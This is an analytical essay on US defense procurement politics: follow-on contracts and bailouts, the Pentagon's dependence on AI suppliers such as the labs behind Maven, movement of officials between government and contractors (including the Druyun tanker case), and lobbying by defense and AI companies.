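The political scientist James Kurth (1972) thought that the help usually came earlier and in a less obvious form. *The Political Economy of Weapons Procurement* describes a "follow-on imperative", in which the government gives the owner of a large production line a new contract, often for a similar weapon, as the line runs out of work. If the line closed, its workers would scatter and the Pentagon would struggle to bring them back. Lockheed's plant in Georgia fits the pattern well, since work on the C-5A arrived as production of an earlier transport, the C-141, was ending.

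Kurth (1984), in *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, paired this with a "bail-out imperative," the pressure to help an arms maker in financial trouble. He compared these economic explanations with strategic, bureaucratic and democratic ones, using the major weapons decisions of the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon administrations. The two imperatives helped to explain many of these decisions, but they didn't easily explain why the government built missiles that carry several warheads, each with its own target. Strategy and the interests of the military bureaucracy seemed more plausible explanations for those missiles, and Kurth concluded that no single theory was enough.

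The timing of a follow-on contract is also weak evidence of why the Pentagon awarded it. A company that has just built a large transport may be the best choice to build the next one. Production lines end regularly and the Pentagon awards contracts regularly, so some contracts will come just as a line is ending by chance.

Curtiss-Wright is the best-known exception. It had been the second-largest manufacturer in the United States and a leading maker of military aircraft, but the government let it decline. Gholz (2000), in *The Curtiss-Wright Corporation and Cold War-Era Defense Procurement*, used its history to test the idea that a military-industrial complex protected its members. Many analysts had taken it as proof of such a complex that the list of top aerospace suppliers hardly changed from year to year during the Cold War. Gholz examined the company's three divisions separately and found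 that the military's own strategic and bureaucratic priorities explained what the Pentagon bought better than the influence of the military-industrial complex, the pull of new technology, or free-market competition did.

Curtiss-Wright also contributed to its own decline. According to *The Jet Makers*, its president expected a depression after the Second World War, so he saved cash and was cautious about new designs. The military bought none of the new designs the company did produce. A later president, a production expert from Ford, cut the engineering staff to save money, which left the company with little chance of winning a follow-on contract.

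| Company | What went wrong | Government's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curtiss-Wright, late 1940s | The military bought none of its postwar designs | No rescue | Gave up building aircraft in 1950 and became a subcontractor |
| Convair, 1947 | Few military orders and a costly airliner | The Air Force bought its B-36 bomber | Survived |
| Northrop, late 1940s | Its airliner didn't sell and the Air Force canceled its bombers | A loan | Survived until its next fighter entered production |
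| Martin, 1947 to 1952 | Airliner losses, then inflation on fixed-price contracts | Several loans | Survived under new management |
| Republic, 1960s | Its only major aircraft contract ended and it lost the next competition | No new aircraft contract | Fairchild took it over |
| Douglas, 1966 | Airliner orders grew faster than it could fill or finance them | A guarantee for part of a bank loan | The banks had lost confidence, and McDonnell took it over |
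| Lockheed, 1971 | Losses on military aircraft, ships and an airliner | A guarantee for bank loans | Survived |

The government helped five of the seven, and four of those survived as independent companies. But the help could depend on one person. When the Martin company asked for a second round of loans in the early 1950s, the head of the government's lending agency refused, partly because he thought the industry had too many companies. Perry would make much the same argument at Aspin's dinner four decades later. President Harry Truman overruled the agency head, but the lenders insisted that the company's founder, Glenn Martin, leave.

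So the government often helps, as Kurth said, but not always. The cases suggest that it cares more about factories and design teams than about independent companies. Douglas lost its independence, but McDonnell took over its business. The government could also do without Curtiss-Wright in the 1940s because many other companies were designing aircraft. By the Pentagon's count, it has had only three suppliers of fixed-wing aircraft since 1998, so Curtiss-Wright is a poor guide to what it would do today.

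Gholz himself doesn't believe that the Pentagon lets the market decide. In *Restructuring the U.S. Defense Industry*, he and Sapolsky blame Congress's "pork barrel instincts" for keeping open more weapons factories than national security requires, and propose that the government pay companies to close the surplus. (Pork barrel spending is public money that a politician directs to voters at home.) Their *Defense Monopoly* likewise argues that the largest firms have too much political leverage for market forces to work. This is compatible with the story of Curtiss-Wright, because members of Congress can protect a plant in their district without caring much who owns it.

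The mergers of the 1990s didn't remove this protection. After Lockheed combined with Martin Marietta and bought Loral, it still ran all three of its original aircraft lines, in California, Texas and Georgia, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Eliminating Excess Defense Production*. It had, however, consolidated its space business, where it also had commercial customers.

A recent contract fits Kurth's pattern too. In March 2025 the Air Force chose Boeing to build its next fighter, the F-47, while Boeing was preparing to close its Super Hornet fighter line near St. Louis. Boeing may have had the better design, but the Pentagon had another reason to prefer it. If Lockheed Martin had won, it could eventually have become the only American company building advanced fighters.

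### Four AI labs under contract

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded four AI labs (Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI) contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Albon (2025) in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. The labs were to develop AI agents, which can carry out tasks in several steps, for uses that the Pentagon described only broadly. The maximum total of $800 million would be less than 6% of the extra money the Pentagon wants for F-35 support through 2031.

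More detail came out in September 2026, after The Intercept sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the labs agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decision-making. The documents describe company engineers working closely with the military and helping shape how it uses their technology. Tools based on the prototypes now run on the Pentagon's classified networks. The records include OpenAI's contract for those networks, but the government hasn't yet released the equivalent documents for the other labs.

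The Pentagon took a sensible precaution against the F-35 problem by hiring four rival labs instead of picking one. It can still come to depend on one of them if that lab's engineers learn a military unit's routines and build their model into the unit's daily work. A rival with an equally good model would then have to learn the same routines before it could take over.

### Maven and the replacement of Claude

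The Pentagon has changed AI suppliers before. It launched Project Maven in 2017 to analyze military intelligence with AI, with Google as its main industry partner. Google withdrew in 2018 after thousands of employees protested, and Palantir soon took over the work.

The project's main product, the Maven Smart System, is now much harder to replace. It collects data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web, and uses AI tools to recommend targets. The military has used it for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Toh and Mullins (2026) report in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that taxpayers funded its development, but that Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military. Similarly, the Pentagon paid for the F-35 but doesn't have all the data it needs to repair the aircraft.

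Maven's tools include language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Anthropic's Claude was the first such model on the military's classified networks, but the Pentagon had to remove it after the dispute of February 2026.

In October 2026, eight months after the order, Toh and Mullins couldn't tell whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. They cite reports that it was using OpenAI's models more widely but struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. However, the Reuters and Fortune articles about the difficulty of removing Claude date from March, only weeks after the order. They are good evidence that the military couldn't switch immediately, but weak evidence that it was still struggling in the autumn.

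Replacing a model is difficult mostly because of the testing. Suppose an intelligence unit uses Claude to read intercepted messages and flag any that mention a missile launcher. A programmer can connect a different model fairly quickly, but the new model may respond differently to the same instructions and miss messages that Claude would have caught. Analysts have to run both models on the same messages, compare the mistakes and rewrite the instructions. The software also needs security approval before it can run on a classified network. A large organization has to repeat this for every task that relied on the old model.

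That could take months, but replacing a fighter takes much longer. The first F-35 squadron was ready for combat in 2015, 14 years after Lockheed Martin won the competition. A replacement would need a new factory, retrained pilots and mechanics, and its own stock of spare parts. By contrast, several labs already sell models that can do most of what Claude does. Labs also release new models so often that the Pentagon has to repeat much of its testing even if it keeps the same supplier.

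The Pentagon is more vulnerable to being cut off by an AI supplier than by a weapons maker. If Lockheed Martin stopped cooperating, the Pentagon could keep flying the F-35s it owns until parts ran short. But it mostly rents its AI, so a supplier that ended the service could leave it with nothing to run. An open-weight model would avoid this, because the Pentagon could keep its own copy.

Maven resembles the aircraft more than Claude does, because leaving Palantir would require the military to move years of data, reconnect its sensors and retrain the people who use Maven to choose targets. If Maven can accept models from several labs, the Pentagon can replace a lab without replacing Palantir, which should strengthen Palantir's position over time more than any lab's.

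Toh and Mullins want the government to regain the ability to build and maintain some of this infrastructure itself, especially the data systems, while continuing to buy commercial technology. They accept that this would be less efficient at first and require hiring experts. The Pentagon faced a similar choice over the F-35's repair data in 2001, when it still had two bidders and could have bought the data more cheaply.

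## People who move between government and its suppliers

To judge its suppliers' work, a government needs people who understand the technology, and many of those people work for the suppliers. The suppliers in turn recruit people who know how the Pentagon buys. Critics call this movement between government and its suppliers the revolving door.

Before John Deutch signed the 1993 memo that let merged companies bill the Pentagon for restructuring, he had sat on an advisory board at Martin Marietta, one of the companies that asked for the money. He later endorsed its merger with Lockheed. *The Value of the Revolving Door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2012) cites this as an example of how an official can favor a former employer. But Aspin and Perry wanted the mergers too, so an official with no ties to Martin Marietta might have signed the same memo.

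### How a change of job could affect decisions

An official who hopes to work for a contractor has a reason to treat it well while in office, even if neither side proposes a deal. In 2010 General James Cartwright, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stopped the Army from canceling a surveillance balloon made by Raytheon. *March of the Four-Stars* (Hartung and Fisher, 2023) reports that he joined Raytheon's board after he retired. He may have been thinking about his next job, or he may have believed the balloon was worth keeping, and Raytheon would have had as much reason to welcome him in either case.

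Former officials can also use their contacts after they leave government. When the Navy tried to retire some of its Littoral Combat Ships, which had persistent technical problems, former officers working for the ships' contractors campaigned to keep them. One of them, Rear Admiral James Murdoch, had run the program for the Navy before he joined Lockheed Martin, which builds one version of the ship. Hartung and Fisher credit these former officers with saving the ships, but that probably overstates the officers' influence, since Congress made the decision and its members had local jobs to protect.

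People who move from a supplier into government may buy from their old employer. James Roche had been an executive at Northrop Grumman before he became secretary of the Air Force. In 2001 he was responsible for choosing the winner of the F-35 competition, and Northrop Grumman was a main partner on Lockheed Martin's winning team. Luechinger and Moser don't show that he favored his old company.

Some officials favor the industry because they already share its views, even without a job offer or an old friend there to influence them. Thomas White argued for privatizing the utilities on Army bases when he was an executive at the energy company Enron, and again when he was secretary of the Army. If he sincerely believed in the idea, selling his Enron shares wouldn't have changed his mind. Ethics rules can address financial interests but not beliefs, and none of the studies below measures this kind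 of influence.

This movement also has a benign explanation. Few people know both what a submarine has to do and how to build one, and most of them learned it in the Navy or at a shipyard. GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) acknowledges that both sides benefit: contractors gain former officials' skills, and the Pentagon communicates more easily with companies that employ them. When Obama nominated William Lynn of Raytheon as deputy defense secretary in 2009, the defense analyst Loren Thompson said that someone without industry experience would lack critical insight, but that such experience would inevitably affect a person's judgment.

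### Former officials at fourteen contractors

GAO produced the best count of how many people move from the Pentagon to its contractors. It matched the Pentagon's records of everyone who left between 2014 and 2019 against tax data and the personnel records of 14 of the largest contractors. Of about 100,000 departing senior officials and acquisition officials (the people who manage programs and contracts), 1,718 were working for one of the 14 contractors in 2019.

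| Contractor | Former officials employed, 2019 | Pentagon contracts, fiscal 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Raytheon Technologies | 315 | $7.5 billion |
| Northrop Grumman | 289 | $4.8 billion |
| General Dynamics | 287 | $4.4 billion |
| Lockheed Martin | 253 | $13.4 billion |
| L3Harris | 168 | $4.0 billion |
| Boeing | 160 | $6.5 billion |
| BAE Systems | 108 | $3.1 billion |
| FedEx | 48 | $1.2 billion |
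| McKesson (medical supplies) | 10 or fewer | $2.7 billion |

The five big primes employed about three-quarters of the former Pentagon officials counted. McKesson sold the Pentagon more than half as much as General Dynamics did, but hired almost none of its officials. This fits the benign and suspicious explanations equally well. A company that sells ordinary medical supplies off the shelf doesn't need to know how the Navy writes a submarine specification, but it also has less to gain from friends in the Pentagon than a company that negotiates its prices.

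Of the 1,718 people GAO found, 94% were acquisition officials below the level of general or admiral. Only 75 were generals or admirals, the group most associated with the revolving door in the popular image of a general joining a board. The 1,718 made up about 0.11% of the companies' workforces, but that share is a poor measure of influence, since one person who knows how the Pentagon will score a bid may be worth more to a company than a large number of production workers.

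GAO's count shows where people went but not what they did there. An earlier GAO survey, which used 2006 data for 52 contractors, gave slightly more detail about the work. It found at least 422 former officials who could have been working on contracts for their old agency, and at least nine who could have been working on the same contracts they used to oversee, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. These figures don't imply that any of them broke a rule.

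The companies often don't know how many of these former officials they employ. Ten of them reported 816 to GAO, while the tax data showed 1,149.

### Where the four-star officers went

In a study for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a less military foreign policy, Hartung and Fisher looked only at the top rank. At least 26 of the 32 four-star generals and admirals who retired between June 2018 and July 2023 went to work for the arms industry.

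The definition of "arms industry" is broad. Fifteen of the officers became directors or advisers of small or medium-sized contractors, and only five or six (the report gives both figures) joined one of the ten largest. Others started consulting firms, worked for lobbyists whose clients included arms makers, or joined investment firms with large defense holdings. Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined Lockheed Martin's board five months after he left the military. Terrence O'Shaughnessy became an adviser to Elon Musk at SpaceX. Arnold Bunch, who had commanded the organization that buys the Air Force's equipment, returned home to Tennessee to run the county schools.

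The study shows that senior officers can usually get industry work when they retire, which matters because serving officers know this. But it can't establish whether the prospect of this work changed their decisions, and it has no comparison group, such as officers who retired from the same posts and took civilian jobs.

Hartung and Fisher reject the argument that companies hire officers for their expertise. They cite a study by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, which found that over 90% of senior officials who joined the industry worked as lobbyists. But only five of the 26 four-star officers in their own sample joined lobbying firms. The two studies cover different people and may define lobbying differently, and an adviser can help a company reach officials without registering as a lobbyist, but the 90% figure still can't be applied to the four-star officers.

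### What investors think an appointment is worth

Luechinger and Moser tried to measure influence through share prices. If investors expect a company to profit from having one of its people in the Pentagon, its shares should rise when the president announces the appointment.

The difficulty is that shares move every day anyway. For each company, Luechinger and Moser first estimated how its shares usually moved with the market. They then calculated:

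abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is its sensitivity to the market. Suppose a company has an α of zero and a β of 1.2. On the day of the announcement the market rises 0.5%, so the company's shares should rise 0.6%. If they rise 1.4%, the abnormal return is 0.8%.

One study covers announcements for every Pentagon post that requires Senate confirmation, from the first President Bush to Obama. About 21% of the appointees' previous positions and about 28% of their later ones were in the private sector, including law and consulting firms. Excluding days on which a company had other important news left 85 usable cases of an appointee with ties to a listed company.

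The average abnormal return on the day of the announcement was 0.82%, or $164 million for a company worth $20 billion. The return was 1.20% for the 39 more surprising appointments, and it was also larger for appointments to the most senior posts. When Luechinger and Moser repeated the calculation for invented dates 30 to 150 trading days earlier, they found no effect, so these weren't just companies whose shares were already climbing. In 13 cases a nominee withdrew or died, and the shares fell by about 0.5%, though with so few cases that could be chance.

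Across 85 cases of companies hiring former appointees, the companies' shares rose by a similar 0.79%, but this result is statistically weaker and depends partly on a few extreme cases.

Conflicts of interest are not the only plausible explanation, although Luechinger and Moser write that it is hard to think of another. Investors can also learn from an appointment what the Pentagon plans to buy. If the president puts a shipbuilding executive in charge of the Navy, investors may expect more ships and bid up the shipbuilder's shares, even if the new secretary never does the company a favor. Luechinger and Moser adjusted for the performance of each company's industry, but an industry index is too broad to rule this out. Investors can also be wrong. An earlier study of companies connected to Vice President Dick Cheney, who had run the contractor Halliburton, found that their share prices did not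 react significantly to news about him.

Investors also often expect an appointment before it is announced, so the change in share price at the announcement understates the value of the connection. If they already think a nominee has a 60% chance, a rise of 0.8% reflects only the remaining 40%, and the full connection would be worth about 2% of the share price. Koch, Luechinger and Moser (2024), in *Prediction Markets, the True Value of the Revolving Door*, used betting odds to correct for this when studying executives and directors who joined the cabinets of Trump's first term and of Biden. Share prices rose strongly for the nominees' companies and fell modestly for those of the runners-up. Investors therefore seem to value these connections, though they may be wrong about the reason.

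### Darleen Druyun and the Boeing tankers

One official who confessed was Darleen Druyun, the Air Force's top career procurement officer from 1993 to 2002. In 2000 she asked Michael Sears, Boeing's chief financial officer, to help find jobs at the company for her daughter and her future son-in-law, and Boeing hired both.

Two years later Druyun was overseeing negotiations to lease 100 Boeing tankers, which refuel other aircraft in flight, for about $20 billion. She was also planning to retire and wanted a job in the industry. The law allowed her to discuss a job with a contractor only if she first withdrew from decisions affecting that contractor. In August 2002 she withdrew from everything involving Lockheed Martin, which was recruiting her. She didn't withdraw from Boeing matters, because she was still working on the tankers.

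Sears admitted in a court statement published by the Department of Justice (2004) that Druyun's daughter had sent him an encrypted email in September encouraging him to recruit her mother, and had later described the job her mother wanted. He also said that Boeing's senior executives discussed the idea, admired Druyun's experience and didn't want Lockheed Martin to hire her.

On October 17 Sears met Druyun alone in a conference room at Orlando's airport. She told him that she hadn't withdrawn from Boeing matters and that they shouldn't be talking about a job, but they discussed one for about half an hour. The next day Sears told four colleagues about the "non-meeting" and recommended a salary of $250,000 with a $50,000 signing bonus. On October 22 Druyun attended a Pentagon meeting about a fair price for the tankers. She withdrew from Boeing business on November 5, retired ten days later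 and joined Boeing in January.

In return, Druyun agreed to a higher price for the tankers than she thought appropriate, which she called a "parting gift to Boeing," and gave the company another manufacturer's pricing data, according to Jablonski's *Former Air Force official gets nine months in prison*. The court records also connected her conduct to several other programs, including an upgrade of the C-130 transport's electronics.

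In the summer of 2003 reporters began asking about the tanker contract and the timing of Druyun's new job. Boeing hired outside lawyers to investigate. Before her interview with them, Druyun emailed Sears the account she planned to give, which left out the meeting in Orlando. Boeing dismissed both Druyun and Sears. Even after she pleaded guilty in April 2004, Druyun lied to investigators. She failed a polygraph and then admitted she had fabricated diaries to support her story, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

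A judge sentenced her to nine months in prison, seven months of community confinement and a $5,000 fine, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Former US Air Force Official Sentenced After Pleading Guilty* (2004). Sears received four months and a $250,000 fine, according to the Department of Justice (2005). The government canceled the lease. In 2006 Boeing paid $615 million and avoided prosecution. According to the Department of Justice's *Boeing to Pay United States Record $615 Million to Resolve Fraud Allegations* (2006), that sum also settled claims that the company had used Lockheed Martin's confidential documents to win rocket launches, so it doesn't show what the tanker scandal alone cost.

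The case proves that a contractor can get a better price by offering jobs, but not how often this happens. Prosecutors had emails, a cooperative company and eventually a confession. An official who hoped for a job but never said so would have left no such evidence.

Admiral Robert Burke, one of the 32 officers in Hartung and Fisher's study, is a more recent case. In 2021 he ordered his staff to give a $355,000 training contract to a company that had promised him a job. He started there the next year on a salary of $500,000 plus stock options. A judge sentenced him to six years in prison in 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Retired U.S. Navy Admiral Sentenced to Six Years in Bribery Scheme*. The contract was much smaller than Druyun's, but a jury convicted him of bribery, while she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge.

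### Cooling-off rules and their gaps

Several overlapping laws restrict what Pentagon officials can do after they leave.

| What the rule forbids | Who it covers | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Representing anyone to the government on a contract or similar matter they worked on personally and substantially | All former federal employees | Life |
| The same, for matters under their responsibility in their last year | All former federal employees | 2 years |
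| Representing anyone to their old agency to influence a decision | Senior officials | 1 year |
| Taking pay from a contractor after certain roles or decisions involving more than $10 million | Officials in those roles | 1 year |
| Lobbying the executive branch on Pentagon matters, including work behind the scenes | Generals, admirals and equivalent civilians | 1 year, or 2 for three and four stars |

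Some officials must also obtain a written opinion from a Pentagon ethics lawyer before a contractor can pay them.

Most of these rules restrict contact with the government but allow work for the contractor. A former official who managed a contract can advise the company on that same contract, provided somebody else contacts the government and the adviser reveals no confidential information. The ban on pay doesn't apply to a division of the company that makes different products. Boeing's executives chose a missile defense job for Druyun because the Air Force didn't buy from that division. If she had withdrawn from Boeing matters in August, she might have been able to take the same job legally. The lobbying ban covers contact with the executive branch, so it doesn't stop a retired admiral from lobbying Congress to save a ship.

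Enforcement is weak. GAO found only a handful of reported violations by former Pentagon staff over a decade, but the Pentagon's inspector general doesn't count alleged or confirmed violations, so the total is unknown. In 2017, a Pentagon product manager worked on a very large cloud computing contract while negotiating for a job at Amazon, and made false statements about it. The inspector general referred the case to the Justice Department, which declined to prosecute.

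People entering government have to sell shares in contractors and stay out of decisions about their former employers, but the White House and the Senate can waive some of these rules. Lynn received a waiver on the day Obama tightened the rules.

In 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to loosen the lobbying ban. Its proposal would narrow the ban to the office or service where a former official had worked, and would drop the restriction on behind-the-scenes work. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD wants to water down curbs to let ex-officials lobby more* reports that the Pentagon argues the current law keeps it from drawing on its former employees' knowledge and could make recruiting harder. The Pentagon also says the behind-the-scenes rule is difficult to enforce, which is probably true, but dropping it would legalize the easiest way around the rest of the ban. Congress rejected a similar request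 in 2020. The House and Senate were still working on the defense bill in mid-September, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026).

### AI developers and government jobs

OpenAI's best-known recent hire from the government is Dean Ball, the main author of the AI Action Plan that Trump announced in July 2025. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, reported that he would lead a new policy team. The lifetime ban probably doesn't restrict him much. It applies to matters that concern specific parties or a narrow group, such as a contract or a rule for makers of military aircraft, and a national AI plan is broader. An official who shaped policy for a whole industry can therefore join one of its leading companies more freely than an official who managed a single contract with that company.

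Other labs are recruiting former officials too. 东方财富网's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), an October article on the Chinese financial site East Money, says that Anthropic had appointed at least two former Trump officials that year, one of them to its board, and that OpenAI had hired at least three. Anthropic was in open conflict with the administration for much of that time, so it had a strong reason to want people who understood Trump's officials. OpenAI had already appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired four-star general and former director of the National Security Agency, to its board in 2024.

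Nobody appears to have published a count of these moves comparable to GAO's. The closest thing is *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026), a list of officials with AI industry ties maintained for the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group. The list can't be used to calculate a rate, because it leaves out officials who left government and went elsewhere. GAO's method would work for AI labs, but its 2021 study considered only companies with more than $500 million in Pentagon contracts in a single year. A lab whose only contract was one of the $200 million awards of 2025 would fall below that threshold.

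Dardari (2026) argues in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* that the industry uses such hires to obtain weak regulation and lucrative contracts. That may be the motive, but the hires alone don't prove that the industry gets either. Luechinger and Moser's test could not have been applied to OpenAI's hiring of Ball, because the company was still preparing to sell shares to the public.

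Technology executives have also moved toward government, some without leaving their companies. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four of them as lieutenant colonels in a new Army Reserve unit, Detachment 201, to advise it part-time on how to use new technology. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. The conflict-of-interest law that Druyun broke also covers reserve officers on duty, so they may not take part in a decision that would directly affect their employers' finances. The law doesn't stop them from persuading the Army that it needs more AI in general, which would help all their companies.

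The same law applied to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 while keeping his position at his investment firm. He sold many of his holdings, and the White House gave him waivers that let him legally work on policy that could affect some of the holdings he kept.

Pay is a stronger reason to join an AI company than it was to join a defense contractor. Boeing's offer more than doubled Druyun's salary. Most civil servants can't earn more than about $200,000 a year, while leading AI researchers can earn millions, much of it in shares. An official who hopes for a job at a lab therefore has more to gain than Druyun did, and a researcher who joins the government full-time gives up far more than a Boeing engineer would. Part-time government posts reduce that loss by letting advisers keep their company jobs and shares, which create the conflict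 of interest.

AI also differs from defense in who has the expertise. The Pentagon has bought fighters for decades, and its pilots and program managers know a great deal that Lockheed Martin wants to learn. Knowledge of how to train and test a frontier model is mostly inside the labs, so the government has to bring it in. Executives advising on what to buy are therefore likely to be a bigger concern in AI than retired officers selling what they know. Recusal, the usual remedy, is also a bigger problem in AI. If an adviser from OpenAI has to recuse themselves because the Army is choosing between OpenAI and a rival, the Army loses its expert when it has to compare the models.

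## Lobbying, together and against each other

Whether a few firms act as one political force depends largely on whether they would gain from the same decision. Most large contractors would gain if Congress loosened the lobbying ban on former officials, so they have little reason to fight each other over it. But they do have reason to fight when Congress debates which company should build the next aircraft, because one contractor's gain is another's loss.

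### Why a few firms can organize more easily

The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why small groups often organize better than large ones. Suppose a new law would be worth $100 million to an industry and a campaign for it would cost $15 million. If five equal firms share the benefit, each gains $20 million, so any one of them would profit even after paying for the whole campaign. With fifty equal firms, each gains only $2 million. They could split the cost at $300,000 each, but every firm is tempted to let the other 49 pay.

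Lobbying together works only for benefits that firms can share. If two companies each spend $15 million lobbying for the same contract, much of the spending cancels out and one of them gets nothing.

Consolidation also doesn't guarantee that the remaining firms will lobby together. In a 2012 study of American trade policy, the economists Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi found that companies in concentrated industries relied more on their own lobbyists and less on a trade association. A big company can afford its own campaign and often wants something slightly different from what its rivals want. The mergers of the 1990s may therefore have made each prime contractor more powerful in Washington without making the group more united.

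### How defense companies lobby

Defense companies lobby jointly through trade groups such as the Aerospace Industries Association and the National Defense Industrial Association. A trade group can oppose a bill that the Pentagon wants, so that no single company has to criticize its main customer. The large contractors also employ their own lobbyists. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, puts the defense industry's federal lobbying at roughly $150 million in 2024. The biggest prime contractors typically spend around $10 million a year each.

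Campaign money is a smaller sum, tens of millions of dollars per two-year election cycle. Federal law bars government contractors from giving company money to candidates for Congress, so they collect donations from their employees through political action committees (PACs).

Contractors also gain support by spreading work around the country. Lockheed Martin advertises F-35 suppliers in nearly every state, which gives almost every senator some jobs to protect. Such claims can exaggerate both the number of jobs and how evenly they are spread. In 2014 William Hartung estimated that the F-35 supported about half of the 125,000 jobs Lockheed Martin claimed, and that more than half of those were in Texas and California.

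### NATO enlargement and loans for arms buyers

In the 1990s, with the Pentagon buying less, contractors looked for buyers abroad. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic wanted to join NATO, and new members would eventually have to replace Soviet equipment with weapons compatible with their allies'. In 1996 Bruce Jackson, a Lockheed Martin executive in charge of strategic planning, became president of the U.S. Committee to Expand NATO, which lobbied senators to admit the three countries. The New York Times reported in 1998 that the six largest military contractors had spent $51 million over two years on lobbying of all kinds, not only for NATO expansion. The Senate approved the three countries' membership that April by 80 votes to 19.

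The companies probably made it easier to approve NATO enlargement, which already had strong support. President Clinton had said in January 1994, two years before Jackson's committee existed, that the question was when, not whether, NATO would take new members. Polish-American voters and many foreign policy experts also wanted enlargement.

Enlargement had created a market for American companies, but their shared interest ended when the new members began buying fighters, which Lockheed Martin and Boeing both wanted to sell them. Poland bought 48 of Lockheed Martin's F-16s in 2003 with the help of an American government loan, while Hungary and the Czech Republic leased Swedish Gripens.

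The industry also campaigned for years for the US government to guarantee loans to foreign governments buying American weapons, covering the bank's loss if the buyer failed to repay. In 1996 Congress authorized up to $15 billion in such guarantees. By late 1998 the Pentagon had issued just one, worth $16.7 million, for Romania to buy drones. Buyers had to pay a fee to cover the risk of default, which made the guarantees unattractive to the poorer countries that needed them most.

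### The right to repair

In 2025 the Army tried to reduce its dependence on contractors for repairs. Its civilian head, Dan Driscoll, gave the example of a control knob on the screen of a Black Hawk helicopter. The Army could make the knob for about $15, but without the manufacturer's permission it had to replace the whole screen assembly for $47,000.

Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Tim Sheehy, a Republican, proposed that contractors give the military fair access to the parts, tools and information it needs for repairs. The Trump administration supported the idea, and the House and the Senate each included a version in their defense bills. The trade associations opposed it, arguing that companies would invest less in new technology if the government could demand their designs, and that commercial firms might refuse to sell to the Pentagon. In December 2025 congressional negotiators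 dropped the repair provisions from the final bill.

This looks like the contractors' clearest joint victory, because they were opposing their own customer. Every prime earns money from supporting the equipment it has sold, and when one keeps repair data from the Army, it doesn't take business from the others. But the negotiators met privately, so we can't tell how much the lobbying mattered. The industry's argument about investment also has some merit, since it is a version of the hold-up problem.

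### Boeing against Northrop Grumman

The Air Force still needed refueling tankers after the government canceled the lease that Darleen Druyun had negotiated with Boeing. In February 2008, the Air Force awarded a contract worth about $35 billion to Northrop Grumman and its European partner EADS, the parent company of Airbus. Boeing appealed to GAO, which found that the Air Force had made significant errors in judging the bids. The Pentagon then canceled the competition and started again.

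Both companies lobbied Congress and advertised in Washington, each promising tens of thousands of American jobs. Members from Washington State and Kansas, where Boeing had factories, attacked the award for sending work to Europe. Those from Alabama, where Northrop Grumman planned to assemble its tankers, defended it. In 2010 Northrop Grumman withdrew, complaining that the new terms favored Boeing's smaller aircraft. EADS bid without it, and Boeing won in 2011.

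The Pentagon and the public learned more from this fight than they would have from a united industry or a monopolist, because each company had a reason to expose the weaknesses in the other's bid. But the dispute also delayed the aircraft for years, and politicians often based their arguments on where the factories were.

### Do contributions and local jobs change decisions?

There is little evidence that campaign contributions change votes in Congress. In 2003 the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of the question. In three-quarters of the results, contributions either had no statistically significant effect or seemed to move votes against what the donors wanted. Even a positive correlation doesn't show that money changed votes, because companies tend to give to politicians who already agree with them.

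The evidence on contracts is a little more worrying. Christopher Witko followed companies from 1979 to 2006 and found that those that gave more to federal candidates later received more contracts, even after accounting for the contracts they already had. This doesn't prove that the donations won the contracts, because companies that plan to expand their government business may increase their donations and improve their bids at the same time. Contributions may help with small contracts rather than with votes on major weapons, since those votes are public and few people notice when a committee member asks an official about a small contract.

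Local jobs matter in some fights, but less than maps of suppliers suggest. Kenneth Mayer concluded in *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* (1991) that members' general views on defense explained their votes on weapons better than contracts in their districts did. In July 2009 the Senate voted 58 to 40 to stop buying the F-22 fighter, although its supporters advertised 95,000 jobs in 44 states. President Obama had threatened a veto, and the Pentagon was also increasing its orders for the F-35, so Lockheed Martin had less reason to fight. Senator Christopher Dodd, a Democrat, still fought to keep the F-22, whose engines came from his state, Connecticut.

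These studies mostly examine votes that members took. If a company's allies in Congress keep a proposal out of the final bill, as happened with the repair provisions, there may be no vote to study. The research therefore probably understates the industry's power to block proposals, but it gives good reason to doubt that the industry can buy a majority for whatever it wants.

### What AI companies spend on lobbying

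The two best-known independent AI labs spend much less on lobbying than the defense industry, but their spending is rising fast. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian article based on Financial Times reporting, gives these figures for federal lobbying.

| Company | First half of 2026 | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about $6.5 million | about the same |
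| Microsoft | about $5 million | about the same |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | nearly doubled |

Anthropic and OpenAI together spent a record $3.17 million on lobbying in the second quarter, and Anthropic alone outspent the chipmaker Nvidia (Stan, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, 2026). In the third quarter Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links a jump in the industry's spending that quarter to criticism from both parties and the prospect of new rules.

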